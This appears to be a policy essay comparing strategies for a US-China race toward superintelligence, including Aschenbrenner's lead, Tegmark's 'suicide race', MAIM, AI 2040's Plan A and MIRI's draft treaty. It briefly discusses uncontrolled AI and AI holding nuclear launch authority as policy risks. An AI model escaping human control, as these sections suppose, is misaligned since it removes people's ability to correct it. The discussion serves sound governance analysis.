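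This changes the result of the worked example. Suppose the leaders value a kept promise at −20 instead of 30, because they expect it to end their rule. Attacking at a cost of 10 is also worth −20 to them, so they would gain nothing by accepting, even if they trusted the coalition completely. The more firmly the coalition committed itself to democracy in China, the more certain the leaders would be that accepting meant losing power.

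Powell shows how a ruling group can prefer war even when peace would be better for the country as a whole. In his model, fighting reduces the country's total resources, but winning improves the group's chance of staying in power. The group may choose a large share of a smaller total over a settlement under which a rival faction could take control. This is more likely when the group expects to win, when fighting would destroy little, and when holding power is especially valuable. Power could easily be that valuable to a ruling party with a monopoly on it, and covert sabotage could be a way of fighting that destroys little.

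Under Aschenbrenner's promise of noninterference, the Chinese Communist Party could do as it liked at home, but governments would have to agree on what counts as interference. For example, an American AI doctor used by hundreds of millions of people could also answer questions about the Tiananmen Square killings of 1989. Beijing would probably demand a censored version, and many Americans would object to providing one. Private companies and activists might also help Chinese citizens get around censorship without Washington's approval.

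The Soviet Union accepted a somewhat similar combination in the Helsinki Accords of 1975. It gained Western recognition of Europe's postwar borders and a promise of noninterference, and in return signed commitments on human rights. Its leaders thought they could control the consequences, but dissidents across Eastern Europe used the text to hold their governments to account. Historians disagree about how much this contributed to the collapse of communism. Chinese officials have studied that collapse closely and would probably be more cautious.

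Defenders of the entente strategy could answer that a ruling party can survive democratization. Taiwan's Kuomintang ended martial law in 1987 and won the island's first direct presidential election nine years later. The Chinese Communist Party might expect to do well too if it had delivered cures and rapid growth. That would make Amodei's terms less threatening, but the party would have to risk democratizing while a foreign coalition held a decisive advantage over China.

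A narrower offer might avoid some of the conflict. The coalition could supply medicines, materials and energy technology, which do not require uncensored access to AI, and leave political change to the Chinese people. But this would give up an important part of Amodei's strategy and help a government that he thinks might use AI to make its repression permanent.

### What happened when the United States offered nuclear technology

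The United States was the only country with the atomic bomb when it made its first offer to the Soviet Union. In June 1946 Bernard Baruch, the American representative on the UN Atomic Energy Commission, proposed an international authority that would own or control all dangerous nuclear activities, from uranium mines to reactors. Its inspectors would be able to go anywhere, and no country could veto punishment for a violation. The United States would give up its bombs once the system was working.

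The Soviet Union wanted nuclear weapons banned and existing bombs destroyed first. Under Baruch's plan, it would have had to admit inspectors and stop its own work while the Americans still had bombs and knew how to make more. It also expected the United States and its friends to dominate the new authority. In July, during the talks, the United States tested two atomic bombs in the Pacific. The commission approved the plan in December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but Soviet opposition prevented it from taking effect.

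Historians disagree about whether any plan could have succeeded, since Stalin had already ordered an urgent bomb programme in 1945. Still, the Soviet refusal is the closest precedent for the offer. The Soviet Union was behind, yet it refused to give up its own project in return for American promises, even though the United States promised to eventually give up its own weapons. Aschenbrenner does not offer to dismantle American superintelligence.

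He could reply that Stalin refused because he expected to catch up, and that a rival facing superintelligence would have no such hope. That is an important difference. The Soviet Union also had a huge army in Europe, and the United States had only a handful of bombs. But a rival losing an AI race would already have a nuclear arsenal, which Stalin did not have in 1946. It might refuse because it could still fight, even if it had no hope of catching up.

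American restraint during the nuclear monopoly is some evidence that a leading state can keep its word. But the United States had few bombs then and faced a large Soviet army, so it had practical reasons not to attack. Its restraint is therefore weaker evidence of how it would behave with an advantage that let it win with few losses.

Eisenhower announced Atoms for Peace in December 1953, more than four years after the first Soviet nuclear test. He proposed that the nuclear powers contribute material to an international agency for peaceful uses such as medicine and electricity. He did not ask the Soviet Union to give up its arsenal in return. Most of the countries that received help had no bomb, and many had little prospect of building one soon.

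The programme helped to spread civilian nuclear technology but also showed how hard it is to separate peaceful and military uses. India's first nuclear test, in 1974, used plutonium from a Canadian-supplied reactor that used heavy water from the United States. A coalition that shared AI would face the same difficulty, perhaps a worse one, because a model that can design drugs might need little change to design biological weapons. The restrictions that made sharing safe for the coalition could also keep the rival permanently dependent on it.

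The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 was more successful. Countries without nuclear weapons agreed not to acquire them and received help with peaceful nuclear technology. The five recognised nuclear powers kept their weapons and promised to negotiate towards disarmament, though China, one of the five, did not join until 1992. Many of the countries that gave up the option of building a bomb also had protection from a nuclear-armed ally, which made the bargain easier to accept.

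The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty shows that many states will accept an unequal arrangement for decades, but it did not require any of the five recognised nuclear powers to accept the lower position that Aschenbrenner offers China.

A few countries have given up nuclear weapons or the means to make them, with mixed results. South Africa dismantled its six bombs around the end of the Cold War, as the threats it had built them to meet were receding. Ukraine, which never had full control of the Soviet warheads on its territory, agreed to give them up in 1994 in return for security assurances from Russia, the United States and Britain. Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and launched a full-scale invasion in 2022. Libya abandoned its nuclear weapons programme in 2003, and Western air power helped rebels overthrow its leader in 2011.

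Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme in 2015 in return for relief from sanctions. International inspectors repeatedly found that Iran was keeping to the limits, but the United States left the agreement in 2018 anyway. Iran then expanded its programme well beyond the limits, and Israel and the United States bombed it in 2025. Chinese and Russian officials know this history, and it gives them reason to be careful about giving up a deterrent that already works.

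### Whether a lead would need continual coercion

Aschenbrenner calls his outlook "AGI realism", the view that superintelligence is a matter of national security and that the United States must lead. One objection is that gaining a lead would not produce a lasting settlement. If rivals could still improve their AI, the coalition would have to keep them behind, perhaps through repeated threats, sabotage or force. China might accept the first agreement and then resist each later demand.

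The United States has often failed to get its way even when it was far stronger than any other country. In 1998, after the Soviet Union had collapsed, the United States could not prevent India and Pakistan from testing nuclear weapons. Its influence has also depended on trade, alliances and institutions that other countries found useful. A race for AI dominance could damage these by cutting economic ties and frightening allies as well as rivals. The coalition might then have little besides military threats to enforce its rules.

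Such an arrangement could also break down if, as Powell describes, a state decides that arming forever to deter an opponent will cost more than fighting once to remove the threat. If the coalition left China's deterrent intact, it would have to maintain its own deterrent and monitor China's AI indefinitely. A future American president might tire of the expense and use the lead to disarm China. Chinese leaders would have to consider this possibility when deciding whether to accept the offer.

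The best reply is that superintelligence might make a lead both durable and easy to enforce. Better monitoring could find secret projects early, so the coalition would rarely need force. Most countries might support the rules because the rules brought them medicines and economic growth. The nuclear order gives this reply some support. More than eighty years after Hiroshima, only nine countries have nuclear weapons, and most of the others have voluntarily gone without them. Aschenbrenner could add that there would probably be more coercion and danger if many governments raced to build superintelligence.

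The argument that superintelligence would make it easy to enforce the rules against China is a reasonable answer to the claim that the coalition would exhaust itself keeping order. It is much less persuasive to China, because superintelligence would also make it easy for the coalition to change those rules or break its promises. To make its promises believable, the coalition would have to leave China able to seriously harm it, and so accept some of the vulnerability it had hoped its lead would remove.

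## Proposals to bargain before anyone has a decisive lead

If the coalition made its offer before it had a decisive lead, China and Russia could still retaliate against a broken promise, so the coalition would not have to give up some of its lead to be believed. Several critics of the race therefore want governments to agree on limits before anyone comes close to superintelligence. Aschenbrenner thinks such an agreement would collapse when it mattered most.

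### Why Aschenbrenner expects a treaty to fail

His main objection is breakout, a secret or sudden dash by one party to gain the capability that an agreement forbids. In *Situational Awareness* he calls hopes for a safety treaty "fanciful". He argues that governments will take the dangers of superintelligence seriously only when they see how powerful it is, and by then they will also see that falling a few months behind could be permanent. Each side would be tempted to cheat and would fear that the other was already cheating.

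The nuclear agreements of the 1980s did not have this problem, because each superpower kept thousands of weapons. Suppose two states each keep 5,000 warheads and one secretly builds another 500. It would have a tenth more than its rival and would still suffer devastating retaliation if it attacked. If both had given up all their warheads, the same 500 would make the cheater the only nuclear power. Aschenbrenner thinks an agreement on AI would resemble the second case. He also cites the naval limits agreed after the First World War, which broke down while military technology was changing quickly.

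His argument depends on a lead of months being decisive, which is most plausible when both sides are already close to superintelligence. A treaty that stopped them much earlier would leave a cheater with further to go. If a violator needed three years to reach superintelligence and inspectors needed three months to notice, the other parties would have about two years and nine months to respond. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran worked on this principle, aiming to keep Iran at least a year away from having enough material for a bomb.

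### A race that nobody wins

Aschenbrenner assumes that whichever state breaks out of a treaty wins. Tegmark disagrees in *The Hopium Wars: The AGI Entente Delusion*. In an arms race, he writes, the winner ends up better off than the loser, but in a "suicide race" both sides lose if either one finishes. He puts AGI in the second category because researchers are closer to building it than to knowing how to control it. Racing would make both countries cut corners on safety, so the race would probably end with an AI that nobody controls.

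If he is right, a losing rival has a second reason to stop the leader. China could believe every American promise and still fear an AI that the Americans could not restrain. The earlier worked example can include this danger. In that example, the rival values its present position at 50, a kept promise at 30 and domination at −50. An attack has a 0.4 chance of success and reduces the rival's payoff by 10. Suppose also that the leader may lose control of its AI unless the attack succeeds, and that the rival values this loss of control at −5,000.

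| Chance that the leader loses control | Value of attacking | Chance of a kept promise needed for the rival to accept |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −20 | 0.375 |
| 1% | −50 | 0.63 |
| 2% | −79 | 0.89 |
| 3% | −109 | No promise is enough |

Above about 2.4 percent, the rival attacks even if it trusts the coalition completely. These numbers are invented, and the example leaves out nuclear escalation and the possibility that the rival would build a dangerous AI itself. But it shows that the coalition may have to convince China that American AI is safe, as well as make its offer more believable.

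The same danger gives the leader a reason to stop, and Tegmark's alternative relies on this. He wants countries to develop "tool AI", meaning controllable AI that helps people with particular goals, such as designing drugs or driving cars. Each country would set safety standards for its own companies, as it does for medicines and aircraft. Regulators require jet engines to have less than a 0.0001 percent chance of failing per hour, and he wants similar guarantees before anyone builds AGI. Once the United States and China had their own standards, they could harmonise them and press other countries to adopt them.

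This plan needs little trust at the start, since each government would be protecting itself, but it needs both to share Tegmark's view of the danger. Amodei and Aschenbrenner accept that AI could escape control but expect to prevent it, and one commenter on the essay suggests that Amodei fears permanent authoritarian rule more than losing control of AI. A government that thought it had solved the control problem would have good reason to carry on alone.

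Tool AI would not necessarily protect a rival's nuclear deterrent either. Tegmark counts today's military AI as tool AI. Pimpale's plan for a disarming strike does not need superintelligence, and the AI it relies on might meet Tegmark's standards. China could therefore be safe from a runaway AI and still face a hundred thousand US interceptors.

### When racing beats its alternatives

An imperfect agreement may still be better than a race. Mateusz, who wrote *Counter-considerations on AI arms races* (2025) for the research group Convergence Analysis, divides the case for racing into four claims:

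1. AI could, in principle, give a superpower a decisive advantage.
2. It would be good for the United States to be the first to have this advantage.
3. The United States can get it soon enough to justify the investment.
4. Trying to get it is the best American policy, even after other countries have reacted.

Only the fourth claim justifies a race, and it does not follow from the other three. China might respond with its own project or an attack. The United States could finish ahead of China and still be worse off than if it had never raced, so Mateusz compares how America would fare after a race with how it would fare under some other policy.

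Mateusz is most doubtful about the third claim. If a decisive advantage is out of reach, the race might end in a standoff like the Cold War, with better weapons on both sides. Or the United States might gain a real but limited advantage, and he asks what it would then do. The United States did not attack Moscow in the 1950s or Pyongyang in the early 2000s, although it was much stronger than either. If it would not attack China either, he sees little point in running the risks of a race to get ahead.

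This goes too far, because a limited lead could help to deter an invasion of Taiwan or win better terms in a negotiation. A supporter of racing could also argue that China will race whatever the United States does. Mateusz found little sign in early 2025 that China was trying to gain a decisive advantage, and he worried that an American project would provoke it to try. That evidence is now old, but he is right that advocates of a race have to show both that the United States could win and that no workable agreement would leave the country better off.

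### Plan A

The most detailed proposal for such an agreement is *AI 2040*, published in July 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo. It describes Plan A, a scenario the group recommends but does not predict, in which the United States and China make a deal in the late 2020s and delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

In Plan A's scenario, China signs the deal partly because it is losing the race. Aschenbrenner expects Beijing to accept American leadership once it knows it is losing, but Plan A offers it something closer to a tie. Scott Alexander, who wrote parts of the scenario, explains in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that neither side has to trust the other, because the deal is supposed to be worth signing even if the other side cheats as much as it can.

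Verification begins with chips. Only a few companies design the most advanced ones and only a few factories make them, so inspectors can track new chips from the factory. Sales records and the high power consumption of large datacentres help both governments find the chips that already exist. The project estimates that they could find 98.5 percent of them. They would move these chips to licensed sites, where each country's auditors could check what the other country was doing. Alexander thinks the monitoring equipment would take one or two years to develop. Rodriguez and Cox (2026), summarising an interview with Kokotajlo, put the initial cost of the hardware in the single-digit billions of dollars.

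Companies would have to publish their AI research, and both governments would raise the limit on AI ability together. In the mid-2030s they would pause at AI about as capable as the best human experts and use it to work on alignment. Alexander reports that a country using the hidden 1.5 percent of chips would need more than a decade to reach a decisive advantage. The deal therefore only has to achieve its purpose before a secret project can catch up.

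The governments would also have to control economic growth. Alexander gives the example of an American economy growing by 150 percent a year while China's grows by 100 percent. After ten years, the American economy would be about nine times larger relative to China's than at the start, and the United States could overpower China without breaking any rule about AI. Plan A confines the fastest growth to special zones that all parties can monitor.

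Under Plan A, China and Russia would keep their nuclear weapons throughout the 2030s. Around 2040, once everyone was confident that the AIs were safe, the AIs would take over the final decision to launch. Human leaders would still run ordinary policy, but an AI could refuse to carry out a nuclear attack. This might prevent a catastrophe, but a weaker nuclear power would have to believe that the AI would still retaliate on its behalf. The United States and China would also eventually have to abandon the principle, agreed by Biden and Xi in November 2024, that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

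### What happens if Plan A breaks down

Plan A would punish a violator by destroying its computers, a threat its creators call Mutually Assured Compute Destruction. This threat resembles MAIM, except that the governments would deliberately make their datacentres easy to attack. According to *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, Tom Davidson's critique for Forethought, the United States would put nearly all its datacentres in Mongolia, within China's reach, and China would put its own in Canada. The chips would also stop working unless they kept receiving encrypted messages from the other country.

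The threat has to work because Plan A allows computing power to keep growing. Davidson calls the accumulated chips "dry tinder". The world's computing power would grow about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase makes an intelligence explosion about five times faster. If the deal broke down in 2033, the explosion would be 25 times faster (5 × 5) than without the deal. If it broke down in 2040, the explosion would be about 600 times faster. A process that would have taken a year could take two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040.

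Plan A would make Aschenbrenner's breakout problem worse in one respect by delaying superintelligence. Inspectors who took several days to confirm a violation might be too late. The violator could also copy its best models to another site before missiles arrived.

Davidson worries most that if one country broke the agreement, the other would decide not to attack. Under Plan A, the fear of retaliation that is supposed to keep the peace between nuclear powers could protect a cheater. If the United States cheated, China could destroy the American datacentres, but it would then lose its own. To stop the Americans from rebuilding quickly, China would also have to destroy their chip factories and robots, and it could expect the same in return, which would destroy much of both economies.

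China would have an additional reason to hesitate before enforcing the agreement, because it would have more to lose than the United States if they destroyed each other's datacentres. In the scenario's figures for 2040, the United States has 35 percent of the world's computing power and China has 20 percent. Each also keeps some older chips in storage, safe from attack, and the United States has 80 percent of those to China's 8 percent. After the attacks, the United States would go from having less than twice China's computing power to having ten times as much.

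Davidson suggests letting highly reliable AI systems destroy a violator's datacentres without waiting for human approval. That would make the threat more believable, because no leader could hold back at the last moment, but a false alarm could wreck two economies. He leans instead towards having governments stop building chips and datacentres while letting software improve slowly, which would leave a violator with less computing power to exploit. The AI Futures Project's *Additional research for Plan A* discusses a version that mainly limits computing power. But researchers may find it harder to understand and control the smaller, more efficient systems that better software makes possible.

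*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, another critique, objects that the plan has no procedure for settling disputes before they reach this point. In the scenario, a Chinese company develops AI that learns continuously. American regulators want to ban it and Chinese regulators do not, so the two presidents bargain and threaten each other until Xi gives way. The critic asks whether the plan is to have "a regularly scheduled Cuban Missile Crisis". The trigger would be as unclear as under MAIM, since experts might disagree for weeks about whether a new training method was dangerous. A country that depended less on AI could also start the destruction on purpose, because its rival would suffer more.

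A Plan A author replied to the critique that even a loosely organised deal would be better than the present situation, and invited suggestions for a better procedure. The reply is fair if the alternative is no agreement, but governments would have to put much of their economies at each other's mercy when they signed, and would probably want to know first how they would settle disputes.

Plan A would also give Russia leverage over the American economy, even though Russia would not have negotiated the agreement. Alexander describes countries other than the United States and China as observers without much of a vote, since they could do little with AI on their own. But Mongolia's only neighbours are China and Russia, so Russian missiles could threaten the American datacentres there almost as easily as Chinese missiles could.

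### The MIRI draft agreement

The Technical Governance Team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) would stop much earlier. Its draft agreement of November 2025 proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would halt progress towards superintelligence until it could continue safely. People could keep using existing AI applications. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a related text from If Anyone Builds It, defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity, and would give an international agency the power to decide which AI development to allow.

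The draft bans training runs that use more than 10²⁴ calculations. It requires monitoring for any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which were the standard for training AI in 2023. Sixteen H100s can perform roughly 1.6 × 10¹⁶ calculations a second, so they would take about two years to reach the limit at full speed, and around five years at a more realistic 40 percent of full speed. A cheater would therefore gain little from a small hidden cluster without a far more efficient way of training AI.

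Besides limiting computing power, MIRI's team would ban research that brings superintelligence closer or makes the agreement harder to verify. The research ban would be harder to police than the limit on computing power, because inspectors can count chips, but a few scientists can work on a new algorithm with little equipment. Aaron Scher, a member of the team, acknowledges in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* (2025) that harmless and dangerous work can be hard to tell apart.

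He considers punishments ranging from sanctions to destroying a violator's infrastructure. A breakout would start from weaker AI than in Plan A, where systems as capable as the best human experts would already be running in both countries, so the other parties would probably have more time to respond. But if the violator were a nuclear power, they would have to decide, as under MAIM, whether to bomb a datacentre and risk a nuclear war.

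The weaker power would keep its nuclear weapons and existing AI. It would have to give up hope of overtaking the leader, but the leader would stop advancing too. MIRI's team accepts that its agreement would end the United States' technological lead, damage the industry and risk exposing secrets to inspectors. The team also admits that the agreement would create some opportunities for authoritarian governments, though fewer than it expects from the present course.

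Computing limits would offer much less protection if someone discovered how to build superintelligence on modest hardware. In an online forum discussion of AI 2040, one reader proposed restricting such knowledge to researchers cleared by both governments. Another pointed out that each government could then secretly run a superintelligence. An agreement might survive this only if both governments were so afraid of losing control of a superintelligence that neither wanted to build one.

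### Objections from supporters of an American lead

Supporters of a lead can point to the Soviet Union, which signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and then ran the largest biological weapons programme in history. Western governments suspected this, but the treaty had no inspectors to confirm it. Plan A's inspections would be far more thorough. But a reader commenting on the AI Futures Project's blog argues that China could still gain by signing and running a secret project, because the agreement would slow the United States even if the secret project achieved nothing.

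In the interview summarised by Rodriguez and Cox, Kokotajlo answers that a secret project using smuggled chips could not keep up with the open projects. That makes a Chinese victory through cheating less likely, but China would still benefit from having slowed the Americans. A hawk would consider a slower pace harmful unless it also made the United States safer.

Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that the terms that would attract China to Plan A would make it unacceptable in Washington. The plan gives Chinese companies access to American algorithms and time to catch up. If the United States kept a decisive lead instead, China would see the agreement as containment. Better inspections would not resolve this conflict, because the two governments would still want different balances of power.

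Davidson shares part of the hawks' concern. If Plan A failed and nobody destroyed the datacentres, China would enter the new race with more computing power and better algorithms than it has now. He thinks a Chinese victory could lead to a global dictatorship, but he still believes Plan A would reduce the danger from uncontrolled AI by more than it would increase the danger of such a dictatorship. The forum critic adds that monitoring nearly all AI use would help governments spy on their own citizens, in democracies as well as in China. The Plan A author replied that this risk would be worse in a race among a few secretive companies and governments.

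China might not want the deal. The critic estimates the American lead at eight months and points out that China leads in batteries, electricity production and industrial robots. If China expected to catch up, it would have little reason to accept such intrusive inspections. The Plan A author conceded this but replied that the United States would then have more reason to want a deal. A bargain is probably easiest when neither government is sure of winning, though each may then prefer to wait for better terms.

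Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* takes a middle position, advising the United States to extend its lead while developing the technology to verify an agreement. The lead would give the United States more time and its negotiators more influence. This keeps an agreement possible without relying on one, but China cannot easily tell whether the United States is extending its lead in order to bargain or to win. Kokotajlo and his colleagues, who support Plan A, give it or something like it a 5 to 20 percent chance of happening.

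### What governments have done

Official talks have produced much less than either draft proposes. In September 2026, after a summit between Trump and Xi, the United States announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", Axios reported. China's statement the next day called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The next exchange is due by November. The incident channel does not limit computing power or let inspectors into datacentres.

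Unofficial talks began earlier. CISS, a security research centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, has held 14 rounds of discussions on AI and security with the Brookings Institution in Washington since October 2019. The two sides have also published reports on terminology. Negotiators would need a shared definition of an intelligence explosion before they could agree to ban one.

Washington's position combines talks with a refusal to slow down. In late September Trump said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News. Perry World House's *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0* quotes Xi urging China to "take the lead and win advantages" in AI. In July 2025 China proposed a world organisation for AI cooperation, to be headquartered in Shanghai. Its stated position therefore leaves room for common rules, but not for rules that would keep it behind the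 United States.

Russia is not part of these bilateral talks. In 2017 Putin said that whoever led in AI would "become the ruler of the world", and in 2023 he called a Western monopoly on the technology unacceptable. Russia has also resisted limits on military AI. In December 2024 Russia, Belarus and North Korea were the only countries to vote against a UN resolution on autonomous weapons. Russia has not said what it would want in return for accepting a limit on superintelligence.

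### What the weaker nuclear power still has to lose

A government has more reason to avoid war while it still has something to lose. The strategies and agreements can therefore be compared by what they would leave the weaker nuclear power at each stage.

| Approach | While the gap is opening | Once one side leads or the agreement is in force | At the end, or if the arrangement fails |
|---|---|---|---|
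| Aschenbrenner's plan | A working deterrent and some hope of catching up | A deterrent that it expects to lose soon | Whatever the coalition allows it to keep |
| Amodei's 2024 strategy | A working deterrent, trade and allies | Fewer allies and perhaps a weaker deterrent | The benefits of AI, but possibly not its political system |
| MAIM | A deterrent and an AI industry exposed to sabotage | The same, as long as sabotage works | Everything, if sabotage leads to nuclear war |
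| Tegmark's tool AI | A deterrent and a growing economy | The same, with the benefits of tool AI | A deterrent, unless military tool AI defeats it |
| Plan A | A deterrent and a chance to avoid defeat | A deterrent and a rich economy exposed to its rival | Its datacentres and factories if the deal fails, or sole control of its nuclear weapons if it succeeds |
| MIRI's draft agreement | A deterrent and existing AI | The same, without the fear of a runaway leader | A deterrent at first, but a new race if the agreement fails |

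Aschenbrenner's plan is most dangerous for the leader in its middle stage, when the weaker power can still do enormous damage but expects to lose the deterrent that makes restraint worthwhile. Plan A and MIRI's draft would reach a bargain before that point. Under either, China would risk losing a secure arsenal and a functioning economy if it attacked, so it would have good reasons to keep the peace even if it distrusted the United States.

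The same reasons make the early agreements harder to enforce. Davidson fears that China might ignore an American violation if it had a great deal to lose, and an American government might ignore a Chinese violation for the same reason. Plan A adds to the problem by making both countries much richer while they wait, which gives them more to lose.

Russia has few advanced datacentres, so a threat to destroy them would hardly restrain it, and access to AI might not compensate its leaders for losing their nuclear deterrent. An agreement that protected Russian missiles from American AI would preserve most of what Russia now relies on. The computing limits in Plan A and MIRI's draft might protect the missiles indirectly, but neither the United States nor China has offered Russia such a guarantee.
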